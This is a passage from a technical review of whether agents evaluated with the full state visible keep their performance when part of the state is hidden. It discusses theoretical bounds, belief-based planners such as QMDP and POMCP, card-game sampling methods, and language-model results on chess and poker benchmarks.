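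The decodability error at step $h$ is the probability that the most likely state is not the true one, averaged over everything the agent might have observed by then:

$$\varepsilon_h = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \max_s b_h(s)\right].$$

If rewards are scaled so that the total always lies between 0 and 1, the sampling agent's loss over $H$ steps is at most twice the sum of these errors:

$$J_{\text{full}}(\pi_{\text{state}}) - J_{\text{part}}(\pi_{\text{sample}}) \le 2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \varepsilon_h.$$

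A single step shows why. Given what the agent has observed, the true state follows the probabilities in the belief, and the agent draws its guess independently from the same probabilities. If the guess matches the true state, the agent acts as it would have if it had seen the state. The guess and the true state can differ only if at least one of them is not the most likely state. Each has probability $1 - \max_s b_h(s)$ of being some other state, so they differ with at most twice that probability.

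To extend this to a whole run, Song and colleagues replace seeing the state with guessing it, one step at a time. They compare an agent that guesses for the first $h-1$ steps and sees the state from then on with an agent that guesses for the first $h$ steps. The two differ only at step $h$, where a wrong guess can lower the score by at most 1, the entire reward. Their average scores therefore differ by at most the probability of a wrong guess at that step. Adding up the differences for all $H$ steps gives the bound.

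With 20 steps and an error of 0.01 at each, the loss is at most $2 \times 20 \times 0.01 = 0.4$. A state-based policy that scores 0.95 with full observability therefore scores at least 0.55 on sampled states. If the error is 0.001, the loss is at most 0.04 and the score is at least 0.91. The bound is also proportional to the number of steps, so with 200 steps and an error of 0.001, the maximum loss is again 0.4.

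The true loss may be much smaller than the bound, as in a simple game that Song and colleagues use in another proof. At every step the state is a fresh coin toss, the agent gets a reading that is occasionally wrong, and it earns an equal share of the total reward each time its action matches the state. With 20 steps and a reading that is wrong 1% of the time, the sampling agent matches the state with probability $0.99^2 + 0.01^2 = 0.9802$ at each step, so it loses about 0.02, a twentieth of what the bound allows. But the chance of at least one mistake is $1 - 0.9802^{20} = 0.33$, so if a single mistake forfeited the whole reward, the loss would be close to the bound.

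The best possible agent does at least as well as the sampling agent, so if we start from the best state-based policy, twice the summed error also limits the unavoidable loss. It doesn't limit the shortfall of an agent that handles uncertainty in some other way. Even an agent that samples as described may do worse if it computes its belief incorrectly. Song and colleagues account for this by adding a second term to the bound, which sums the absolute differences between the probabilities the agent uses and the correct ones over all steps. If these differences total 0.02 at each of 20 steps, the agent could lose a further 0.4, even though a better reasoner with the same sensors would be nearly certain of the state.

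Decodability error depends on whether old observations stay useful. Suppose a sensor indicates which of two tables a can is on, and each reading has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. If the can stays where it is, the error falls to 2.8% after three readings and 0.9% after five. If someone moves the can to a random table before each reading, the error stays at 10%.

Song and colleagues prove a general version of this for sensors that give a misleading reading with probability at most $\delta$. If actions have deterministic results, the sampling agent's loss is at most a constant times $\delta$, however long the task is. If the results are random, there are tasks in which every agent that can't see the state becomes steadily more likely to depart from the best state-based policy as the task gets longer, no matter how much it remembers. The deterministic result is mainly a qualitative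 guide, because it guarantees that errors shrink over time only if $\delta$ is below about 1/1,700.

### Teaching a robot that sees only images

Song and colleagues then ran experiments on three simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite: making a two-legged walker run, a dog walk and a humanoid walk. They first trained an expert that saw the true state, including joint angles and speeds. Then they trained a student to imitate the expert while seeing only the last three camera images, which is called expert distillation. They tried both behaviour cloning, in which the student learns from recordings of the expert, and DAgger, in which the student acts for itself and the expert supplies the action it would have taken in each situation the student gets into. For comparison, they also trained policies from images without an expert, using reinforcement learning, which is learning from rewards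 by trial and error.

The images seem to leave out things the expert relies on. Networks trained to predict the humanoid's state from images did well on joint angles but badly on the limbs' rotation speeds. On a scale where always predicting the average gives an error of about 1, the error was 0.006 for the left elbow's angle and 0.82 for the left ankle's rotation speed. Part of this may come from the networks rather than the images.

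Without randomness in the movements, DAgger produced the best policies in all three tasks and took less computing time than reinforcement learning. Behaviour cloning performed comparably on the walker but worse on the dog and the humanoid. The researchers then added motor noise to make the results of actions random, with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 on the humanoid. Reinforcement learning beat DAgger at the higher noise levels, and its lead generally grew with the noise. Giving the student two, three or four images made no difference, but more images sometimes helped reinforcement learning. This fits the theory, in which randomness can leave an imitator with an error that a longer memory doesn't remove.

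In another experiment, the researchers trained experts with motor noise from 0.1 to 0.5 and distilled each into a student for an environment with noise of 0.2. The expert trained at 0.2 should be the best when the state is visible, but it didn't produce the best student. Some experts trained with more noise produced better students, by a wide margin on the humanoid and a small one on the dog. A tester who chose an expert by its score with the state visible would probably have missed the one that produces the best student.

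Song and colleagues attribute this to how smoothly an expert's actions vary. If an expert grips a can in almost the same way wherever it stands, a student that misjudges the can's position by a centimetre still does roughly the right thing. An expert trained with more noise can't rely on precise movements, so it tends to act similarly in similar states. They show that the decodability error in their bound can be replaced by action-prediction error, the probability that the best guess of the expert's action is wrong. Confusing two states adds nothing to this error if the expert would do the same in both. When they removed the motor noise from the student's environment, the noisier experts lost their advantage.

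They also varied the length of the noise-free tasks from 50 to 450 steps. After scaling the rewards so that length alone would make no difference, they found that students fell further behind in longer tasks, clearly with behaviour cloning and less clearly with DAgger. A short test may therefore understate the loss in a long deployment. But the student in all these experiments is a newly trained network, so the results measure how much of a state-based skill survives the change of input. This is not quite the same as testing one agent in two settings.

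### How much an agent has to remember

An ideal agent uses its entire history, but real agents have limited memories. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, prove that a short window of recent actions and observations is nearly as good if every observation is informative enough. Their condition is called $\gamma$-observability. It requires that for any two beliefs $b$ and $b'$

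$$\lVert O^\top b - O^\top b' \rVert_1 \ge \gamma\, \lVert b - b' \rVert_1,$$

where $O^\top b$ gives the probability of each observation under belief $b$, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. In words, people who disagree about the state must also disagree, to a proportionate extent, about what the sensor is going to show. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has a $\gamma$ of 0.5. If the café robot's camera can point away from the table, so that the image is the same with or without a can there, $\gamma$ is zero.

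Suppose two robots receive the same observations and take the same actions, but one has just been restarted and assigns every state equal probability. Under $\gamma$-observability, their beliefs grow more alike on average, which is called belief contraction. In the informal version of the theorem by Golowich and colleagues, the expected difference between their beliefs after $t$ steps is at most $S(1-\gamma^4)^t$, where $S$ is the number of states. The restarted robot's belief soon nearly matches the other's, so little is lost by forgetting what happened before the window.

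Song and colleagues point out that the rate guaranteed by the full theorem is uselessly slow, because the theorem divides $\gamma^4$ by $2^{40}$, about a trillion. For sensors that mislead with a probability $\delta$ of less than one eighth, they prove a much better bound on the expected difference, $2\sqrt{S}\,(8\delta)^{t/2}$, where $S$ is the number of states and $t$ the number of observations. With 100 states and a sensor that misleads 1% of the time, the bound falls to about 0.01 after six observations. If the sensor misleads 10% of the time, reaching the same level takes 69.

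A short window also makes planning feasible, though it still takes a lot of computation. With 10 possible observations and 4 actions, there are $40^6$, or about 4 billion, windows of six steps, but about $10^{80}$ complete histories of 50 steps. A planning program can treat each window as if it were a state in an ordinary MDP. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) extends the approach to agents that don't know the rules of their world in advance. For a fixed $\gamma$, the computing time in both cases is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than any fixed power of the task's size but more slowly than exponentially. Golowich and colleagues also prove that no planning method can do substantially better in general, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about computation.

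Planning over windows lets testers approximate $J^*_{\text{part}}$, the score of the ideal agent, in small tasks with good sensors. It can also show that an agent's short memory isn't necessarily a handicap. But belief contraction means only that two observers come to agree, and both may still be uncertain when they do. In the coin-toss game, they agree after one reading, but each is still wrong 1% of the time. The contraction rate is also a poor guide to how well agents will do. Song and colleagues used trained networks to estimate it for their three tasks. The dog task looked worst by this measure, but it was the task where reinforcement learning came closest to the best score.

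### Why copying an expert can fail

Imitating the best state-based policy can produce a poor agent, even with an informative sensor and unlimited data. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* for tasks with one step, two states, two observations and two actions. For any $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, there is such a task in which the imitating agent's score is below the best possible by almost $(1-\gamma)/4$ or more, which is about an eighth of the full reward when $\gamma$ is 0.5.

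A café example shows how this can happen. The robot has to carry a cup and can move fast or slowly. The expert sees into the cup. It moves fast if the cup is empty, which scores 1 instead of 0.99, and slowly if the cup is full, which scores 1 instead of 0 because moving fast would spill the coffee. The student has a blurry image that leaves it 60% sure that the cup is empty. If it matches the expert's frequencies, it moves fast 60% of the time and scores

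$$0.6 \times (0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.99) + 0.4 \times (0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 1) = 0.76.$$

Always moving slowly would score 0.994. The expert's actions show which speed is better in each case but not by how much, and the student needs to know that to weigh one risk against the other.

The student also cannot learn to look for information by copying an expert who never needs to. For example, the expert would not tilt the cup towards the camera first, so the student would not learn to do so.

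Cai and colleagues also give a condition under which distillation works. If the first observation determines the initial state, and the previous state, the last action and the new observation together always determine the new state, a student can learn to track the state exactly and act as the expert would. This takes an amount of data and computing time polynomial in the size of the task. So before using an expert's score on a fully observable test to predict the student's score, a tester should ask whether the student can work out the state, or at least the right action, from what it receives.

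This warning applies to one way of making an agent. It doesn't imply that an agent trained with the full state visible must fail when the state is hidden, or that one trained by distillation has failed in a given task. An evaluator can test for either failure directly.

### Hard to plan for, but not hard to test

Older results suggest that finding the best policy is much harder when the state is partly hidden. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) note in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that existing methods find the best policy in polynomial time when the state is visible. They proved that the partially observable version with a finite number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Most computer scientists believe that such problems have no fast general solution. Golowich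 and colleagues note that later researchers showed that even getting within a fixed margin of the best score is PSPACE-hard.

Planning is harder when the task has no fixed end. *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proved that no algorithm can always decide whether some plan has more than a given probability of success. The journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, covers a broad class of problems with an infinite or indefinite horizon, including those in which later rewards count for less. When later rewards count for less, a planner with enough time can still get arbitrarily close to the best score by ignoring the distant future, but it can't always determine whether the best score reaches an exact threshold.

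These results are about finding the best policy, not measuring a given one. To estimate an agent's average score, a tester only has to run the agent repeatedly with the state hidden. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, 738 independent runs are enough to estimate the average to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, however many states the task has. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of bounded quantities. Calculating the average exactly, which testers rarely need to do, is much harder. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that even for a policy with a short description, the problem is complete for a class called PP, which lies between NP and PSPACE.

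Because $J^*_{\text{part}}$ is hard to compute, a tester may know that an agent scores 0.6 with the state hidden but not whether 0.6 is nearly perfect or a sign of serious weakness. A fast program can be optimal in every fully observable task of this kind, but unless PSPACE-complete problems have fast solutions, no fast program is optimal in every partially observable one. So even a perfect record on fully observable tests would not show that a fast program is optimal whenever the state is hidden. These results concern the worst case, so a particular café may still be easy.

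When the state is visible, there is always a best policy that looks only at the current state, so an agent without memory can get a perfect score. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) shows that when the state is hidden, the best memoryless policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy with the state visible.

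Konsta and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts one or two squares to the left or right of a goal. It can see how far away the goal is but not on which side, and each attempted move works half the time.

| What the agent can do | Average steps to the goal |
|---|---|
| See which side it is on | 3 |
| See only the distance, and remember earlier moves | about 4.74 |
| See only the distance, and choose left or right at random | 10 |
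| See only the distance, and follow a fixed rule without memory | infinite |

The first figure is the average over the four starting squares, each of which needs two or four steps, but Konsta and colleagues give it as 4. The agent with a memory can work out which side of the goal it is on as soon as a move changes its distance from the goal. An agent with a fixed rule always moves in the same direction when it is one square away, so on one side of the goal it moves away every time and never arrives.

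If testers know that an agent has no memory, they can look for situations like this before deployment. If the agent does have memory, a fully observable test gives them no reason to think it will use that memory well. The result also doesn't show that every memoryless agent will do badly, since one of them solved the grid as fast as an agent with full sight once the two sensors were in the right places.

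### A visible state in an unfamiliar world

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) show in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that whether a task is fully observable for an agent also depends on what the agent learned in training. An agent trained on a limited number of levels or rooms may see everything in a new one and still not know how it works, because it doesn't know which of the possible worlds it is in. Ghosh and colleagues treat this missing fact as a hidden part of the state and call the result an epistemic POMDP. The initial belief in this POMDP is the probability of each possible world given the training data, and the agent's average score in the POMDP is its expected score in a new world.

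One of their examples is a guessing game in which the agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and has to name it. If it guesses wrong, it loses a point and guesses again with the same picture. The game is fully observable because the picture determines the right answer. The agent can learn to name the training pictures correctly on the first guess, so what it would do after a mistake makes no difference there.

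Suppose the agent then sees an unfamiliar picture that, given its training data, is 80% likely to be a shirt and 20% likely to be a coat, and it can guess up to 20 times. An agent that always names the most likely item will say "shirt" 20 times if the answer is "coat", so its average score is $-0.2 \times 20 = -4$. An agent that tries "coat" after its first mistake averages −0.2. Both score zero on the training pictures. The second agent does better because it uses the result of its first guess as evidence, just as it would have to if part of the state were hidden.

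Ghosh and colleagues also propose a training method that represents this uncertainty with several policies, each trained on a different part of the available levels. The method improved scores on unseen levels in Procgen, a set of video games whose levels are generated by a program.

A fully observable test can therefore give some evidence about how an agent handles uncertainty, but only if it uses levels the agent wasn't trained on and lets the agent recover after a wrong answer. Even then, it covers only uncertainty about how the world works, so an agent that drops a wrong guess about a picture may still never think to look behind the menu for the can.

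## Planning over beliefs, and programs that pretend the state is known

Some planning programs solve a task as if the state were visible and then apply that solution when the state is hidden. They provide a direct test of transfer, because we know both how well they do with full information and how they deal with uncertainty. If they do as well on a task as programs that plan over beliefs, an agent that can solve the visible version needs little more than an accurate belief about the state to solve the hidden one.

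### A shortcut that fails when waiting is free

The simplest of these programs is QMDP, which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995) described in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. QMDP first solves the fully observable task. This gives it a value $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action, which is the total reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting perfectly with the state in view. To act under uncertainty, it averages these values over its belief,

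$$Q(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a),$$

and takes the action with the highest average. The average allows for the agent's uncertainty now, but every $Q(s,a)$ in it assumes that the uncertainty will be gone after the next action.

QMDP gets the best possible score, 5.16, in the one-round tiger problem. Listening loses 1 point and opening the safe door gains 10, so QMDP values listening at 9. It values opening a door that hides the tiger with probability $p$ at $10 - 110p$, which is more than 9 only if $p$ is below 1/110, or about 0.9%. A lead of two readings leaves a 3% risk and a lead of three leaves 0.5%, so QMDP listens until it has a lead of three, as the patient agent does.

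If we add a "wait" action that has a reward of 0, reveals nothing and changes nothing, it is no use to an ideal agent. But QMDP gives waiting a value of 10, calculated as if the agent will then see the tiger and open the safe door. Listening is still worth only 9, and opening a door is worth less than 10 unless the agent is certain, so an uncertain QMDP agent waits. Waiting leaves its belief unchanged, so it waits forever and scores 0.

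When the tiger is visible, waiting and opening the safe door are both worth 10. If rewards lose 1% of their value with each step of delay, waiting is worth only 9.9, so QMDP opens the safe door at once. When the tiger is hidden, QMDP still waits, because it would open a door only if the chance of finding the tiger there were below 0.1%, and it never listens to find out where the tiger is. Adding the useless wait action therefore ruins QMDP's play when the tiger is hidden without changing its score on the visible test.

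This also shows that QMDP listened only because listening lost the least reward of any way to pass a turn, not because it provided information. If the readings were pure noise and there were no wait action, QMDP would still value listening at 9 and would keep listening forever, losing reward each time.

A planner that values information works out what it would do after each possible reading. One reading is not enough to justify listening here, since listening once and then opening a door averages −7.5, which is worse than waiting for nothing. But the planner could listen twice, open a door if the readings agree, and otherwise give up and wait. That averages

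$$-2 + 0.7225 \times 10 - 0.0225 \times 100 = 2.98,$$

so it should start listening. If it looks two readings ahead again after each one, it ends up following the patient agent's policy.

Testers can still use QMDP to bracket $J^*_{\text{part}}$, the best possible score with the state hidden, which is often too hard to compute. QMDP's estimate is an upper bound, because seeing the state from the next step onwards can't lower the best possible score, and the score QMDP actually gets is a lower bound. In the original tiger problem the bracket runs from 5.16 to 9, and with free waiting it runs from 0 to 10. A narrow bracket means that planning over beliefs could add little to QMDP's score.

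Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018) observe that planners built on fully observable solutions work well on some partially observable problems and fail catastrophically on others. They attribute the failures mainly to the lack of any incentive to gain information.

### POMCP: one tree for all the possible states

Exact planning over beliefs is too slow for large tasks. *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) introduced a faster method, Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning (POMCP), which relies on random sampling. POMCP needs a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a new state, an observation and a reward. The program represents its belief as a collection of sample states, called particles. If the can is on the table in 800 of 1,000 particles, the program gives that location a probability of 80%.

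Before each real action, POMCP runs many simulations and stores the results in a search tree. Each node of the tree stands for a history $h$, meaning a sequence of actions and observations. A simulation has four steps:

1. Draw a particle at random and treat it as the true state.
2. While the history is in the tree, choose the action $a$ with the highest value of $V(ha) + c\sqrt{\log N(h)/N(ha)}$. Here $V(ha)$ is the average reward that followed when earlier simulations took $a$ after $h$, and $N$ counts visits. The second term favours actions that the program has rarely tried, and the constant $c$ sets how strongly.
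3. When the history leaves the tree, add one new node and choose the remaining actions by a simple rule, such as at random.
4. Update the counts and averages along the path.

When time runs out, the program takes the action with the best average. It then keeps only the branch that matches the real observation, and the particles that reached that branch become its new belief.

POMCP avoids QMDP's mistake because its search tree branches on observations rather than states. In the tiger problem, simulations with the tiger on the left and simulations with it on the right both pass through the node "waited, heard nothing". The program keeps a single average return for each door at that node, and both averages are bad. After "listened, heard the tiger on the left", most of the simulations have the tiger on the left, so the right-hand door has a better average. Silver and Veness prove that the program's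 values converge to the optimal ones in tasks of finite length if the belief is correct.

"Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs" compared POMCP with a simpler program that tracked its belief in the same way but didn't build a search tree. The simpler program simulated taking each available action and then following a simple rule. In one task, a robot on Mars has to find out which rocks are valuable, sample those and leave.

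| Grid size and number of rocks | States | No tree | POMCP | Best score of earlier planners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7, 8 rocks | 12,544 | 9.46 | 20.71 | 21.46 |
| 11 × 11, 11 rocks | 247,808 | 8.70 | 20.01 | 21.56 |
| 15 × 15, 15 rocks | 7,372,800 | 7.56 | 15.32 | too large to run |

Tracking a belief and using it well are therefore separate abilities. Both programs also had the same hints about which actions to prefer, yet the one without a tree scored about half as much as the other, or less.

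In Battleship, however, the tree helped only slightly. Silver and Veness attribute this to small differences between the values of the actions and a lot of random variation in the results. Another likely reason is that every shot reveals whether a ship is there, so a player who only tries to hit ships gathers information anyway.

POMCP reuses a model of how the world works, but not the solution to the fully observable task. It also needs a model of the sensors, which a fully observable test does not provide.

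### Robots that plan for several outcomes

Task and motion planning means choosing both the steps of a robot's job and the movements that carry them out. Most planners assume that the robot sees the full state and that its actions have predictable results. *Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning with Uncertainty and Risk Awareness* (Curtis, Matheos and colleagues, 2024) presents TAMPURA, a planner that drops both assumptions.

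TAMPURA starts from a set of controllers, ready-made programs for short jobs such as picking up an object. Engineers describe each controller's conditions and possible effects in terms of the robot's belief. For example, before the robot picks up an object, it must be nearly certain of the object's position to within a small distance. The café robot needed this kind of threshold in place of the condition "the can is at the location". The description may also include a chance that the object breaks, which depends on whether the robot believes it is glass. This can make it worthwhile to inspect the object first.

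The program first looks for plans as if it could choose the outcome of each action. It simulates these plans to learn how often each outcome occurs. It then builds a small MDP whose states are groups of similar beliefs, solves it with the learned probabilities and runs the first controller in the solution. After updating its belief, it plans again if it has reached a situation that the small MDP doesn't cover.

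Curtis and colleagues compared this with two simpler planners that used the same controllers and learned probabilities in the same way. One assumed each action would have its most likely result. The other could assume any possible result, with a penalty for unlikely ones. Both tracked the robot's belief about the hidden state, but neither made plans that could cope with several outcomes. The table gives the average reward over 20 simulated runs, with later rewards counting for less.

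| Task | TAMPURA | Most likely result | Chosen result with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to a goal, unsure of own position | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Stack objects whose positions are uncertain | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Put all objects of one type in a bowl, with unreliable recognition | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Find and pick up a hidden object | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Fetch blocks while losing track of own position | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
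| Hit a puck with unknown friction into a target area | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

The standard errors are as high as 0.11, so the differences in the stacking task are too small to be meaningful and the puck result is uncertain. The results for the hidden-object and block-fetching tasks are clearer. In the block-fetching task, the robot's estimate of its position becomes less and less certain unless it visits a beacon, so it has to make a detour to avoid later mistakes.

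Curtis and colleagues explain that the simpler planners are good enough for stacking because the robot can recover from most failures and each observation has only two possible results. These planners do badly when mistakes are irreversible or when there are many possible observations. The driving task needs only one or two controllers, so a planner has few chances to choose badly.

The three robots had the same controllers, so a test of each controller separately, such as the one QACE provides, would have rated them equally. But in the search for the hidden object, one robot scored about twice as high as the others.

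### Playing cards as if they were face up

Game programmers use a shortcut much like QMDP, called perfect-information Monte Carlo sampling (PIMC). *Optimizing αμ* (2021) describes its use in card games. For each possible move, the program samples ways the unseen cards could lie and solves each deal as if all the cards were face up. It then makes the move with the best average result. Russell and Norvig's AI textbook calls this "averaging over clairvoyancy".

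In *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling* (2010), Long, Sturtevant and colleagues report that Matthew Ginsberg's bridge program GIB, introduced in 1998, got most of its strength from PIMC. By 2001 GIB was reputed to be the strongest bridge program in the world, roughly equal to human experts. Yet Ian Frank and David Basin had shown in 1998 that PIMC is prone to two kinds of error, however many deals it samples.

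They called the first error strategy fusion. Suppose a player can either win for certain now, or play on and later have to guess which opponent holds the queen. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. In every sampled deal the solver is given the queen's location and picks the right opponent, so PIMC values playing on at 1, the same as the certain win, and may choose it. A real player would guess right half the time and average 0. QMDP makes the same mistake when it waits for the tiger to become visible.

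Long and colleagues point out that strategy fusion does harm only if a better move is available. If the alternative to playing on were a certain loss, PIMC would correctly rank playing on higher, although it would predict a score of 1 and get 0 on average.

The second error, non-locality, comes from ignoring what an opponent's choices reveal. If an opponent could have won on the previous turn by playing the ace, but didn't, we can infer that they don't have it. PIMC may still deal them the ace in half of its samples, because its solver is designed for games with all the cards face up, where a position's value depends only on what can happen next.

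Programmers have since found partial remedies. *MAPLE* (2026) describes one that, like POMCP, builds a single tree whose nodes are sets of states the player can't tell apart. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (2024) presents a version of PIMC that treats the cards as known only from a later point in the game. This version improved play most in games where strategy fusion matters most. In bridge, PIMC was still the state of the art two decades after Frank and Basin's critique, according to *The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge* (2019).

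### Predicting when the shortcut works

To find out why such a flawed method plays so well, Long and colleagues generated artificial games and varied three properties:

- *Leaf correlation* is the probability that the last choice in the game makes no difference to the result.
- *Bias* is the probability that one particular player wins when the last choice makes no difference.
- The *disambiguation factor* measures how quickly players learn the hidden facts. At each of a player's turns, the experimenters halved the set of states that the player considered possible with this probability, then halved each resulting set with the same probability, and so on. At 0 the players never learn anything directly, and at 1 they see everything.

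For each combination of values, they generated 10,000 games of eight moves. PIMC played each game twice, once from each side, against a Nash equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can beat on average over the two sides. A player that moved at random also faced this opponent.

PIMC did worst when leaf correlation was low. If the last choice determines the outcome, a program that assumes it will know the state by then has no basis for choosing among its earlier moves. Bias had a smaller effect, with PIMC doing somewhat better in games that favored one player.

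PIMC lost most at middling values of the disambiguation factor and improved sharply as the factor approached 1. At low values it lost little, but so did the random player, because so much depended on luck that even perfect play gained little. A small loss compared with the best possible agent may therefore mean only that skill makes little difference in the task.

The researchers then measured the same properties in real games by playing them out with random moves. In Skat and Hearts, trick-taking games in which each player in turn plays a card and one player wins them all, leaf correlation was between 0.8 and nearly 1, and disambiguation was about 0.6. Every card played in these games reveals something, whether or not the players want information, and the result is usually settled before the end. In artificial games with similar measurements, PIMC lost only about 0.1 points per game to the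 equilibrium player, on a scale from −1 to 1, and did about 0.4 better than random play.

A separate check on Skat agreed. With three tricks left, only about 15% of games were still undecided. In 3,000 of these, PIMC's mistakes cost it an average of 0.42 tournament points per deal compared with a nearly optimal solution. Over a tournament of 180 deals, that comes to

$$180 \times 0.15 \times 0.42 = 11.3 \text{ points},$$

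while luck makes tournament scores vary with a standard deviation of 778. The check covers only the last three tricks, so PIMC may lose more earlier on.

Kuhn poker is at the other extreme, with a disambiguation of 0, because each of the two players gets one card from a three-card deck and neither sees the other's card before the betting ends. Its leaf correlation is 0.5. Against an equilibrium opponent, PIMC did as well as the equilibrium strategy. But against an opponent that knew how PIMC played and exploited it, PIMC lost 0.166 bets per game as the second player, where the equilibrium strategy wins 0.056.

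The predictions were right for these games, but Long and colleagues note that the real games they tested lie at the extremes, with none in between.

### Ordinary chess knowledge in the fog

In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king. A player may have to consider a million possible positions, and sometimes a billion. Zhang and Sandholm's *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) presents Obscuro, a program that plays this game better than any human. It scored 97% in 100 games against players of varying strength and won 16 of 20 games against the player ranked first in the world.

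Obscuro keeps a list of all the positions that fit its observations and samples up to a few hundred of them. From these it builds a game tree in which each player must act the same way in positions they can't tell apart. It calculates an approximate equilibrium for this tree, extends the tree where play might go under that equilibrium, and repeats both steps until time runs out. Because the tree includes what the opponent can and can't see, the program can bluff.

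But it evaluates the positions at the ends of the tree with Stockfish 14, a program for ordinary chess that assumes both players can see the whole board. To measure how much this helps, Zhang and Sandholm replaced Stockfish's evaluation with a crude formula that counts only the pieces and the squares each side can see. The full program scored 81.9% against the crude version in 1,000 games. Knowledge from fully observable chess therefore helps a great deal when part of the board is hidden, at least in a program that handles the hidden information separately.

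The crude version still scored 55% against the previous best program for the game, so the search matters too. None of these comparisons included a program that applied Stockfish to sampled positions and averaged the results, as PIMC would, so we don't know how well a program using Stockfish's evaluation would play without planning over beliefs. Zhang and Sandholm say the evaluation could be reused because the two games are so similar, and that other games may need one learned under hidden information.

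### Language models at chess and poker

Language models have no separate solver that we can inspect, but we can compare their rankings in games with and without hidden information. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports rankings from a platform run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle, where Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in both chess and Werewolf in February 2026. In Werewolf, villagers talk to work out which players are secretly werewolves. This suggests that rankings carry over from chess to a game with hidden information, but two models from the same family are weak evidence about other models.

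The evidence from poker is less clear. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models each play 5,000 hands of two-player Texas Hold'em against a superhuman poker program. They measured the models' losses in big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per 100 hands, correcting for luck.

| Player | Result per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning setting | −16.0 ± 3.0 |
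| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 8.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 ± 7.5 |
| Grok 4 | −60.0 ± 15.1 |
| A program that never bets and folds whenever it can't check | −64.6 ± 3.3 |

Gemini 3 Pro came sixth. This isn't clear evidence that poker reverses the chess ranking, because the model's margin of uncertainty overlaps with those of the models just above it, and the two rankings cover different sets of models. Other results suggest that chess and poker rankings agree. In Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, a test with 17 models and ten players at a table, GPT-5.2 came first and Gemini 3 Flash was marginally behind. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 won both a chess event (*OpenAI's o3 Crushes Grok 4 In Final*) and a nine-model poker tournament (TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*). Testing whether chess rankings predict poker rankings would require long matches of both games between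 the same models with the same settings.

The kinds of failure are more informative. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its own hands, for instance by treating two cards of different suits as suited. A fully observable test could reveal that fault, since the cards were in the prompt. But the models also didn't seem to consider the range of hands that they or their opponent might hold. When the opponent opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its very best cards, so a clever opponent could infer its hand from the raise. This risk doesn't arise in chess, where both players can see the whole position.

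Even this benchmark measures only part of the problem, because the poker program doesn't adapt to its opponents and so doesn't exploit predictable play. As with PIMC in Kuhn poker, the models could lose much more against an opponent that adapts.

### Measuring these features before deployment

A tester can use a simulator to measure several features that favour transfer before anyone builds a partially observable test. One is how much the choice of action matters in the states the agent might confuse. The tester can compute this, like leaf correlation, from the fully observable task alone, but should also record how much a wrong action loses. Long and colleagues' artificial games had only wins and losses, whereas in the tiger problem opening the wrong door scores 110 points less than opening the right one.

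Another is whether an agent can recover from a wrong guess. The tester can start fully observable runs from the situations that wrong guesses would lead to, such as a gripper closed on nothing or a glass already knocked over, and measure how much of the score the agent can still earn. If it can still earn nearly the full score, acting on a mistaken belief does little harm, as long as the agent notices the mistake.

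The third is whether information arrives without the agent seeking it. To measure this, the tester needs a model of the sensors and should track how quickly the set of possible states narrows when the agent follows the policy it would use if it expected to see the state at the next step. Long and colleagues used random play instead, which works for card games because every move reveals a card. In the tiger problem with free waiting, random play would include some listening, so it would suggest that the agent will learn where the tiger is, even though QMDP never listens.

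If there are opponents, the tester should also include some that learn from the agent's behaviour.

Even when all these features are favourable, an agent needs an accurate belief about the hidden state. PIMC does well at Skat partly because it keeps a complete record of which cards have been played. A language model that fails to track them could play perfectly when every hand is visible and still lose at Skat.

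## Reinforcement learning agents trained and tested on matched tasks

The designers of a planning program choose how it treats uncertainty, so we can often predict where it will fail. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning has no written rule for this, so researchers have to test what it does when part of the state is hidden. They use paired tests, in which two versions of a task differ only in what the agent can observe.

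There are two ways to run a paired test. A tester can train a network on the fully observable version of a task and then run the same network on the partially observable version, as happens when people deploy an agent they have tested only with full observability. Or the tester can train a separate network on each version, which measures how well a network architecture learns to cope with hidden state. An early study did both, but the larger benchmarks that followed do only the second.

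### Screens that go blank

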